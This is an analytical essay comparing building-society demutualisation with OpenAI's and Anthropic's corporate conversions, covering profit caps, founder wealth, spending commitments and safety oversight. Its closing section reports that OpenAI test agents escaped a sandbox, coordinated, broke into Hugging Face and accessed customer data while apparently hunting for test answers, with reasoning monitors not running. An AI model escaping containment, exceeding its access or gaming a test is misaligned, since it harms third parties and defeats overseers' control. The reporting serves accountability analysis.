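| What limits fell away | Legal limits on funding and lending | Caps on investors' returns; the nonprofit's control of management | No comparable legal limit |
| Who supervises | A building society regulator before, a bank regulator after | Two attorneys general; the SSC | Directors whom the LTBT elects |
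| Whether takeover threatens | Not before; after up to five years of protection, yes | Hardly, while the nonprofit appoints the directors | Hardly, while Class T and Class F last |

In the row on limits, the labs look more like American thrifts than British building societies, because AI developers had no comparable legal limits to escape. The nearest equivalent is a California law, SB 53. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to comply with the safety framework it published to satisfy that law. Changing its corporate form did not remove this obligation, so if a lab's conduct changes after conversion, looser regulation is an unlikely cause. The disadvantage is that a lab partly writes its own limits, whereas a building society could not raise its own ceiling on wholesale funding.

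#### Staff and investors already held equity

Conversion gave building society managers their first shares in the business, but many people at the AI labs already held equity. Anthropic had ordinary investors from early on, and its listing mainly made their shares easier to sell. If equity encourages risk-taking, some of the effect should have appeared years before either conversion, and the change at conversion should be smaller than it was at the building societies.

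OpenAI's removal of its profit caps was a bigger change, because a cap can discourage gambling. In the earlier example of a lender with assets of 100 and deposits of 95, shareholders get 6 from the safe plan and either 15 or nothing from the risky one. If a cap limits them to 10, the risky plan pays them only 5 on average, so they choose the safe one. Any cap below 12 has this effect.

OpenAI's caps were too high to restrain investors on most decisions. An early investor with a cap of 100 times the original stake still gains from a gamble that triples the company's value. The caps could restrain investors only once the company was close to extraordinary success. But OpenAI's founders wrote the mission with that situation in mind, so the caps were more relevant than their size suggests.

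They also gave the nonprofit something like a mutual's residual claim. Suppose the caps limited everyone else to a total of *C*. If the company ended up with a value *V* above that, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*. It now gets 0.26*V*, ignoring the warrant. The two are equal when

*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* ≈ 1.35*C*

The nonprofit is better off with its new stake below that point and worse off above it. In effect, it gave up most of its claim on extreme success for a much larger share of ordinary success. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so nobody outside the company can calculate *C*.

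#### The public never had a vote

Someone harmed by an AI system, unlike a member of a mutual, may be neither a customer nor an owner. That person cannot demand payment for the risk, withdraw money or vote against the managers. This was also true before the labs converted. The owners could already gain from risks that fell on other people, so conversion did not create that incentive, though it could strengthen it.

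At OpenAI, the attorneys general can act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which partly makes up for the beneficiaries' lack of a vote. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent for them to oversee. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's law on PBCs lets only shareholders go to court if a company disregards its public purpose. The people with the most direct interest in Anthropic's safety therefore have no legal representative who is entitled to enforce its mission, and they depend on the trustees to choose good directors.

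#### Part of the lock survives

At the labs, investors gained freer claims while the guardians kept real powers, much as in American mutual holding companies. The guardians' control is a little less secure at the labs, though, because a mutual holding company owns most of its thrift's shares. OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and Anthropic's LTBT has no economic stake, so both rely on special voting rights that richer shareholders may one day want to renegotiate.

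The surviving lock also protects the managers. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile bid from Elon Musk. If the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the business, Class N protects them from shareholders without doing much for the public. Protection from takeover still helps safety somewhat, because it removes one of the pressures that theory suggests pushed the converted lenders towards risk. It does not reduce competition from other labs, and competition was enough to loosen lending standards at the large mutual societies of the 1930s.

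### Whether guardians protect a mission or endanger it

According to Gioino, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, argues that powerful guardians can damage the mission they are supposed to protect.

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee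 permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter conclude from this that guardians who bear none of the financial cost of a decision may impose a very large one on investors. They argue that the people who control the money or the staff then fight back, which can leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon had to take him back. He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, as he understands it, investors can end the trust. He argues that guardians who know this will avoid extreme decisions and so are more likely to keep their influence.

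The Ben & Jerry's case supports only part of this argument. It shows that guardians can provoke a reaction that defeats them. But Unilever got its way within about a year without a formal right to abolish the board, so investors evidently had other ways to resist. The fall in Unilever's value is also hard to attribute to the dispute, since a share price can drop over several months for many reasons. Guardians who delay a dangerous AI model may also get more support from staff, regulators and the public than Ben & Jerry's board got in a dispute over where to sell ice cream, although OpenAI's experience in 2023 is a reason not to count on the staff.

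A bigger problem is that the removal power weakens the guardians in the cases for which a lab needs them. Fried expects them to "back off" if investors really dislike their plans, and investors will object most to the safety measures that cost them most, such as a long delay to a profitable model. AI Lab Watch raised much the same complaint, doubting that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. Fried's description also predates the public prospectus. If founders and employees can now overrule the trust, Anthropic's arrangement still restrains the trustees, but no longer in the way he recommends.

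To give OpenAI's nonprofit more independence and capacity, Not For Private Gain calls for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, a chief executive for the nonprofit who is independent of the PBC, and full-time staff for the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. It also asks OpenAI to publish the SSC's exact powers and confirm that those powers and the nonprofit's Class N rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. Fried suspects that those terms are not secure either. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement because investors disliked the structure.

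The same people sit on both of OpenAI's boards, and the two sides worry about different consequences. Not For Private Gain warns that directors who also run the business will never use the nonprofit's powers against it. Fried agrees that they are "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon, but thinks a structure has to work for decades and that later directors may be less friendly to management. Both could be right, in which case the nonprofit board is too weak a check on the business now and may become unpredictable later.

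More staff and independent directors would help with the first problem but not the second, because a well-staffed committee could still lose a confrontation with investors and employees. A power to remove guardians restrains those who act rashly but does nothing about those who fail to act.

The scope of a guardian's power probably also matters. Ben & Jerry's directors could act on almost anything that touched a broad social mission, and OpenAI's board in 2023 could replace the chief executive. The SSC has the narrower power to require safeguards for a particular model or hold it back until they are ready. Such a delay costs investors less than a change of leadership, and the committee can justify it with test results, so investors have less reason to fight it, provided the committee learns about the risk early enough to ask for the delay.

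## What founders, staff and investors gain when an AI lab converts

When OpenAI removed its profit caps in October 2025, its investors and staff gained a claim on money that would otherwise have gone to its nonprofit. Anthropic never had caps, and its founders were already worth billions on paper before the company listed. At both companies, people who influence decisions about AI models have a lot of money that depends on the share price. Anthropic's founders have also kept control of the company.

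### How a profit cap works

According to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, OpenAI implemented its profit caps through profit participation units, a cross between stocks and bonds. OpenAI's 2019 announcement promised capped returns to investors and employees, so both groups stood to gain when the caps were removed.

Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of a lab, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the cap starts to matter once the lab is worth more than $100 billion. Suppose also that the lab has a 90% chance of ending up worth $50 billion and a 10% chance of ending up worth $1 trillion.

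| What each receives | Lab worth $50bn | Lab worth $1tn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with the cap | $0.5bn | $1bn | $0.55bn |
| Nonprofit, from the amount above the cap | nothing | $9bn | $0.9bn |
| Investor without the cap | $0.5bn | $10bn | $1.45bn |

Lifting the cap transfers $900 million on average from the nonprofit to the investor, even though returns would have stayed below the cap in nine cases out of ten.

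Removing the cap also changes what the investor wants the lab to do. If a faster release raised the chance of the trillion-dollar outcome from 10% to 11%, a capped investor would gain $5 million on average and an uncapped one $95 million. The uncapped investor would therefore accept much more risk elsewhere for that extra percentage point.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up

After the restructuring, the nonprofit held about 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft about 27%. Other investors and current and former staff held the remaining 47%. Estimates of how much the nonprofit gained or lost in the exchange differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because they measure different things.

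Under the earlier plan to buy out the nonprofit, Altman suggested a price of $40 billion. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $157 billion, on condition that it left the nonprofit structure. Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how a price below the company's eventual value could still benefit both sides. If a lab is worth $30 billion under a nonprofit and $100 billion without one, a buyer can offer the nonprofit 40% of the new company, which is worth $10 billion more than the whole lab was before. A low price is defensible only if nonprofit control was greatly reducing the company's value.

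Elon Musk then offered $97.4 billion. Astral Codex Ten repeats a rumour that he expected the board to refuse and wanted to make it harder for them to justify accepting $40 billion. If the rumour is true, the bid is poor evidence of what the nonprofit's interest was worth.

The $130 billion figure from October 2025 is 26% of a $500 billion valuation. It measures what the nonprofit received, excluding the warrant and control rights, and doesn't account for what the nonprofit gave up. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for over $500 billion. He cites financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps limited everyone else to about $272 billion in total.

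With that estimate, the nonprofit's new stake is worth more than its old claim only if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $368 billion. The size of any loss depends on how uncertain OpenAI's future value is. In each row below, the company is worth $500 billion on average. The figures ignore the nonprofit's warrant and the small ordinary stake it held under the old structure.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Old claim above the caps | New 26% stake | Nonprofit's loss |
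|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn for certain | $228bn | $130bn | $98bn |
| Even chance of $1tn or nothing | $364bn | $130bn | $234bn |
| One chance in ten of $5tn, otherwise nothing | $473bn | $130bn | $343bn |

Mowshowitz's lower figure is therefore reasonable if OpenAI is mostly a bet on extreme success, as he argues. His higher figure is impossible at a $500 billion valuation, because the nonprofit would have lost only $370 billion even if it had owned the entire company. That figure requires a valuation closer to $1 trillion, which he discusses as a possibility if OpenAI goes public.

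Both figures also depend on Levine's estimate, which Mowshowitz considers too low. OpenAI has since raised more money, which probably increased the total investors could receive under the caps. If that total had reached $400 billion, the nonprofit would have gained $30 billion in the first row and lost $170 billion in the second.

An extreme estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if it builds artificial general intelligence. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", but OpenAI's founders designed the caps for roughly this situation.

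Defenders of lifting the caps usually argue that OpenAI could not have raised enough money with them. Mowshowitz replies that it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on earlier investments. He also doubts that investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have demanded refunds once the company was worth $500 billion. This answers the threat of refunds well, but existing investors could still have refused to put in more money until OpenAI removed their caps.

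He is fairly positive about the control rights, and thinks they will matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits if they last and the nonprofit uses them wisely.

### Altman's dismissal and the pending share sale

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff had a large financial interest in a dispute over control. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees had been about to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Within days nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal. According to Astral Codex Ten, he replaced most of the board's idealists with conventional business figures.

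The staff had other reasons to sign. The board had barely explained its decision, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 interview that employees had heard only two options, his return or the destruction of the company. She thought some wanted the money from the share sale, while others were loyal to their colleagues, cared about the work or feared retaliation.

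Almost everyone signed, so the letter doesn't show how much money mattered compared with these other motives. A better test would compare employees who had millions of dollars at stake with new recruits who had almost nothing to sell. The episode does show that staff could defeat the guardians while the profit caps and full nonprofit control were still in force. If money was an important reason, it was already working against the mission lock two years before the conversion.

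Staff did not need the conversion to sell shares either. In early October 2025, a few weeks before the conversion, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at the $500 billion valuation.

### What Anthropic's founders, investors and staff hold

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). A holding of 240 million shares is worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83. Each founder has pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

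Each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. Existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in total, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026). That is almost exactly seven times the number each founder sold, so the seven founders were probably the only sellers.

Most of the founders' wealth predates the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued their holdings at the price of the latest private funding round. At that price, each founder already had about 70% of the $19.9 billion. Some of the later increase may reflect the company's prospects rather than the listing. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the founders must hold their remaining shares for up to a year, though some of these shares are eligible for release after about six months.

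The Anthropic founders' giving pledges are not legally binding, and the company's filing describes them as revocable. A founder who keeps the pledge need not lose influence, because founders keep their say over the controlling share as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder could therefore reduce a $19.9 billion holding to about $400 million and still help to direct the company.

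Outside investors gained more in total than the founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the combined stakes of Amazon and Google at about $316 billion, more than twice the seven founders' combined stakes. The venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, about 16 times its investment. A cap on returns of 100 times the investment, like the one OpenAI set for its earliest investors, would not have limited that gain.

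*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies bought shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, and that five of them already supply it with chips or computing capacity. Those five can profit from Anthropic's growth as both suppliers and shareholders.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they donate. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each donated by newer employees. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion. If all the pledges came from half of the 5,300 current employees, the average would be nearly $9 million. Many staff therefore probably have fortunes of their own in Anthropic shares.

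### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth $70.3 billion at the offer price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offer price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

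It is unclear from the public description how the later steps are calculated. If each step is 50% of the original baseline, a tenfold rise would contain 18 steps and could raise the fund's share to 41%. If each step is 50% above the one before, the same rise would contain five steps and could raise the share to 15%. In either case, the share grows with Anthropic's success, somewhat like the OpenAI nonprofit's old claim. But OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to everything above the caps, whereas additions to Anthropic's fund are at the board's discretion.

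The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a separate charity. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between different kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, and has not announced when the fund will start paying out. The fund could do a lot of good, but it isn't a safeguard on how Anthropic develops AI, because Anthropic controls it.

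### Which way the gains push safety decisions

Members of a converting building society received a single windfall, worth hundreds or sometimes thousands of pounds, and gave up control, so the payment affected how they voted but not how the bank later lent. An Anthropic founder's gain changes with the share price, and the founder helps make the decisions that affect it. This gives the founder a reason to move fast when investors reward a new model, and to be careful when an accident could ruin the company. A founder with a $19.9 billion stake has much more to lose than a society's manager had, but an AI disaster could do far more than $19.9 billion of harm to other people.

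Founders who keep control can delay a model without outside shareholders dismissing them for it. If the founders want to release quickly, however, their control removes a possible check on them. Staff wealth is more worrying for the mission lock, because guardians who block a profitable release may have to face employees whose savings depend on it.

The pledges could reduce the founders' financial motive, because most of any rise in the share price would go to charity. How much this matters depends on what else they care about. Suppose that delaying a model would cut the value of a founder's shares by 10%, but would also lower the chance of a disaster that destroys the company by *p*. Let *W* be the value the founder puts on the shares, and *H* the amount the founder would give up to prevent the harm to other people. The founder gains from delay if

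*p*(*W* + *H*) > 0.1*W*

A founder who cares only about money has an *H* of zero and will delay only if *p* is more than 10%. Pledging 80% of the shares doesn't change that threshold, because it reduces the cost of delay and the loss from a disaster by the same proportion.

Suppose that *H* is $20 billion. Without a pledge, *W* is $19.9 billion and the founder will delay if *p* is more than 5%. A pledge makes the founder considerably more careful if they value only the $4 billion left after giving, because the threshold then falls to 1.7%.

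However, a founder who cares that much about other people probably also cares about what $16 billion of donations could achieve. If the founder values donated money as highly as money kept, *W* is still $19.9 billion and the threshold returns to 5%. The wish to give may even encourage larger financial gambles, because a charity might do nearly as much good with a second $10 billion as with the first, while the same money would add little to one person's comfort.

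Matched donations create a similar incentive for staff. When a longer-serving employee donates one share, charities receive four, so each $1 rise in the share price gives them another $4. Staff who want a higher share price for charity can oppose a costly delay as strongly as those who want to get rich.

The founders' pledged donations would stay tied to Anthropic's share price until charities had received the shares and sold them, which may take a long time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

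## Funding and safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic since conversion

Building societies typically borrowed more from the markets after converting. At those that later failed, boards and supervisors missed or discounted warnings, and some kept expanding while more careful lenders cut back. At an AI lab, the equivalents would be larger fixed obligations, weaker written limits on development, overseers who lack staff or independence, and decisions to continue despite warnings.

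OpenAI's record since October 2025 contains some evidence of all four, but it also includes delays and a shelved model that one would not expect from the lenders' history. Anthropic's most important changes came before its listing in November 2026.

### Spending commitments

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments, which would bring it to over $1 trillion. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895 billion. But its revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, so it can meet these commitments if growth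 continues for a few years, even at a much slower rate.

The commitments resemble a bank's wholesale funding because they are fixed, so a fall in revenue comes mostly out of the shareholders' money.

The danger of a sudden collapse is much smaller than it was at Northern Rock, where about half of the wholesale borrowing was for less than a year. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about 8%, falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on that date, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale. Together, these sums would cover those payments almost four times over. Northern Rock's lenders could bring it down by declining to renew their loans, whereas a nervous supplier would normally have to wait for Anthropic to miss a payment before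 acting.

The two firms' mismatches also run in opposite directions. Northern Rock borrowed for short periods and lent for decades. Anthropic has bought computing capacity years ahead, but many of its customers can presumably leave at short notice. Its main financial risk is therefore that demand falls short of expectations or competition forces prices down. Price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. It would still have the computing capacity it had paid for and might be able to resell it.

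For safety, the more important effect is on the cost of delay. Suppose a lab expects to earn $20 billion in a quarter if it releases a new model on time, but $16 billion if it delays the model for more testing. The table compares three ways of paying for computing.

| How the lab buys computing | Profit without delay | Profit with delay | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rental, which it can cut in line with revenue | $20bn − $15bn = $5bn | $16bn − $12bn = $4bn | $1bn |
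| Long-term contract at the same price | $20bn − $15bn = $5bn | $16bn − $15bn = $1bn | $4bn |
| Long-term contract, a fifth cheaper | $20bn − $12bn = $8bn | $16bn − $12bn = $4bn | $4bn |

Anthropic is moving from the first row towards the third. It blamed most of its $567 million third-quarter operating loss on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It plans to replace that computing as its own dedicated infrastructure becomes available. In the example, the lab always earns at least as much profit with the cheaper contract as it would by renting. But a delay costs four times as much under the contract, which gives managers a stronger reason to release on time.

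Anthropic took on these obligations before it listed. In May 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) described reported agreements to pay Google $200 billion over five years, Amazon $100 billion over ten and Broadcom $63 billion by 2027. The agreements total $363 billion and were reported six months before Anthropic's shares began trading. Semafor called this a change of strategy for a company that had been fairly frugal compared with its largest competitors. The converted building societies mostly took on heavy market funding after conversion, whereas Anthropic sold shares to help pay for commitments it had already made.

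Some of the suppliers are also large shareholders. Their contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, although Zinner points out that this does not mean they have used those rights to pressure the company. In Jensen and Meckling's theory, creditors restrain a borrower because they lose money if its gambles fail. Anthropic's suppliers have a similar reason to object to a gamble that could bankrupt it, but no particular reason to object to one whose harm would fall on the public. A long safety delay might worry them more.

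OpenAI's obligations are harder to measure because it is still a private company. In an informal statement in November 2025, shortly after the restructuring, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that may well be out of date. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, gives one example, a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring.

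OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, with $50 billion coming from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, up from $500 billion four months earlier. Removing the profit caps probably helped. However, a lab can raise money on this scale without a stock market listing. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public.

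### Changes to OpenAI's written limits

OpenAI has two documents that govern dangerous capabilities. The Preparedness Framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, is its own policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one.

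| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a breach | None set by law | Penalties under SB 53 |
| If a model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for input |
| Who judges the risks | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
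| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The newer framework does not replace the older one, so OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn any of its earlier promises. But SB 53 sets penalties only for breaking the newer, weaker framework, which leaves out some of OpenAI's most demanding promises. Before SB 53 there was no penalty for breaking a framework of this kind, so the law may still be stricter than it was before conversion.

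The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it was 17 months old and omitted the SSC's power to stop a release. It also lacked safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model had those capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary judgment that Astra, then its next model, might have critical capabilities in cyberattacks. It paused some training and testing and promised new safeguards and an updated framework. On August 28, it restarted its largest training run.

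This record supports both sides. OpenAI did stop some work, as its policy required, and made a considerable sacrifice in doing so. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards when it needed them instead of following standards written in advance. That is a fair criticism of the planning, but it isn't good evidence that conversion caused the problem, because OpenAI had left the same gap in April 2025, when its profit caps and full nonprofit control were still in place.

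Critics also object that OpenAI's mission statement no longer refers to safety, a concern Fortune (2026) reports after reviewing the company's filings over the years. One critic, Ebrahim, argues that the omission will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The omission probably matters less than it seems to, because the restructuring agreements separately require directors of the PBC to put the mission first on safety and security.

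### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause development in certain circumstances regardless of what its competitors did. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists this among the main complaints of Anthropic's critics. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as confirming the change. By his account, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs do not, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

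The case for dropping the promise is that a pause by one lab might just hand the lead to a less careful one. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if Anthropic stays in front, 8% if it pauses and a rival takes over, and 1% if everyone pauses. If *q* is the probability that the others would follow Anthropic's example, a pause reduces the risk only when

1*q* + 8(1 − *q*) < 5

which means that *q* must be more than 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who thinks that rivals would ignore the example should therefore oppose a unilateral pause, even if they care only about safety. The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which its managers have an obvious interest in believing. If the rival's risk were also 5%, a pause would be worth trying at any chance of being copied.

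Building societies similarly complained in the 1980s that limits on their business let banks take their customers. After a public debate, Parliament loosened the limits for all societies, whereas Anthropic could change its promise by itself.

Under the new position, whether Anthropic's restraint takes effect also depends on its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason not to pause alone. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, though a company selling shares has reason to sound ordinary.

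Anthropic dropped the promise nine months before its shares began trading, so the decision is hard to attribute to the listing. The LTBT's appointees became a majority of the board two months after the decision. Anthropic may already have been preparing to list, in which case the expectation of public shareholders could have influenced it, but competition could explain the decision equally well.

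### The SSC and the nonprofit's board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its main power, which is to delay model releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had formally asked for two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's surviving mission lock works, because a delay costs money and the committee got what it asked for.

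OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so the delays are less informative about the committee's independence than they could be. A three-day delay to finish a test would show much less independence than a three-month one. The lack of resistance is also ambiguous, because managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept.

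Its capacity is the weaker point. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, mostly for grantmaking and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd because the nonprofit's most important remaining power is over safety, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have been giving a considered view of the nonprofit's role.

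Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second OpenAI director to sit only on the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as only the minimum the agreement required, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also suggests that the timing may have been related to publicity after the Hugging Face breach in July. Both points may be true, but OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing someone much less critical.

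In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He believes rapid acceleration could bring that risk very soon. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the public should judge AI developers by their "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also joined the SSC, where the nonprofit needs his expertise.

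The directors' business interests are another problem. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed its $20 billion contract with the company. Altman also has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These investments mean that some of the people who are supposed to put the mission first would gain if OpenAI spent more and grew faster, even without owning shares in OpenAI. They don't prove that a director made a bad decision about safety.

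The agreements also require the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first anniversary of the restructuring fell in late October 2026, and no report appeared to be public by early December. This may not violate the agreements, because a report on the first full year could reasonably come out some weeks after the year ends. The delay still matters, because this report is the obvious place for OpenAI to explain what the SSC did before and after the breach.

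### Outside assessors

Both labs gave independent assessors access in the autumn of 2026. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

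A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The arrangements include a secure space on site, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

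Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank on behalf of its regulator. METR has similar access but less power. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can restrict or close the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds and is there at Anthropic's invitation. Access still seems valuable, because Northern Rock's reported arrears looked excellent until somebody examined how the bank had calculated them.

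Both labs became easier to inspect after or shortly before they converted, which counts against a simple forecast of decline. But the new access came after the most serious safety incident either company had reported and while state and federal officials were investigating, so outside pressure may have done more than either lab's mission lock to bring it about.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's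 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand why it mattered. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

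OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 is the closest match to the lenders that carried on despite warnings. It isn't a clear case of risk-shifting, because there is no public evidence that anyone weighed the danger against the commercial benefit and chose the benefit. Staff may not have understood what they were seeing. But part of the harm fell on another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

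The breach also exposes a gap in the mission lock. The SSC's best-documented power is to delay a release, and OpenAI had not released these models. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could in principle have acted earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told it about the warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. The Frontier Governance Framework has the same weakness, because it largely leaves out models that only OpenAI uses.

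In October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions the state had secured ensured that OpenAI would prioritise safety. On November 16, 2026, he sued both the PBC and the nonprofit. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation.

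No court has yet tested these allegations, and some of the evidence is open to interpretation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The total could include many trivial cases, depending on what counts as losing control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI also says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

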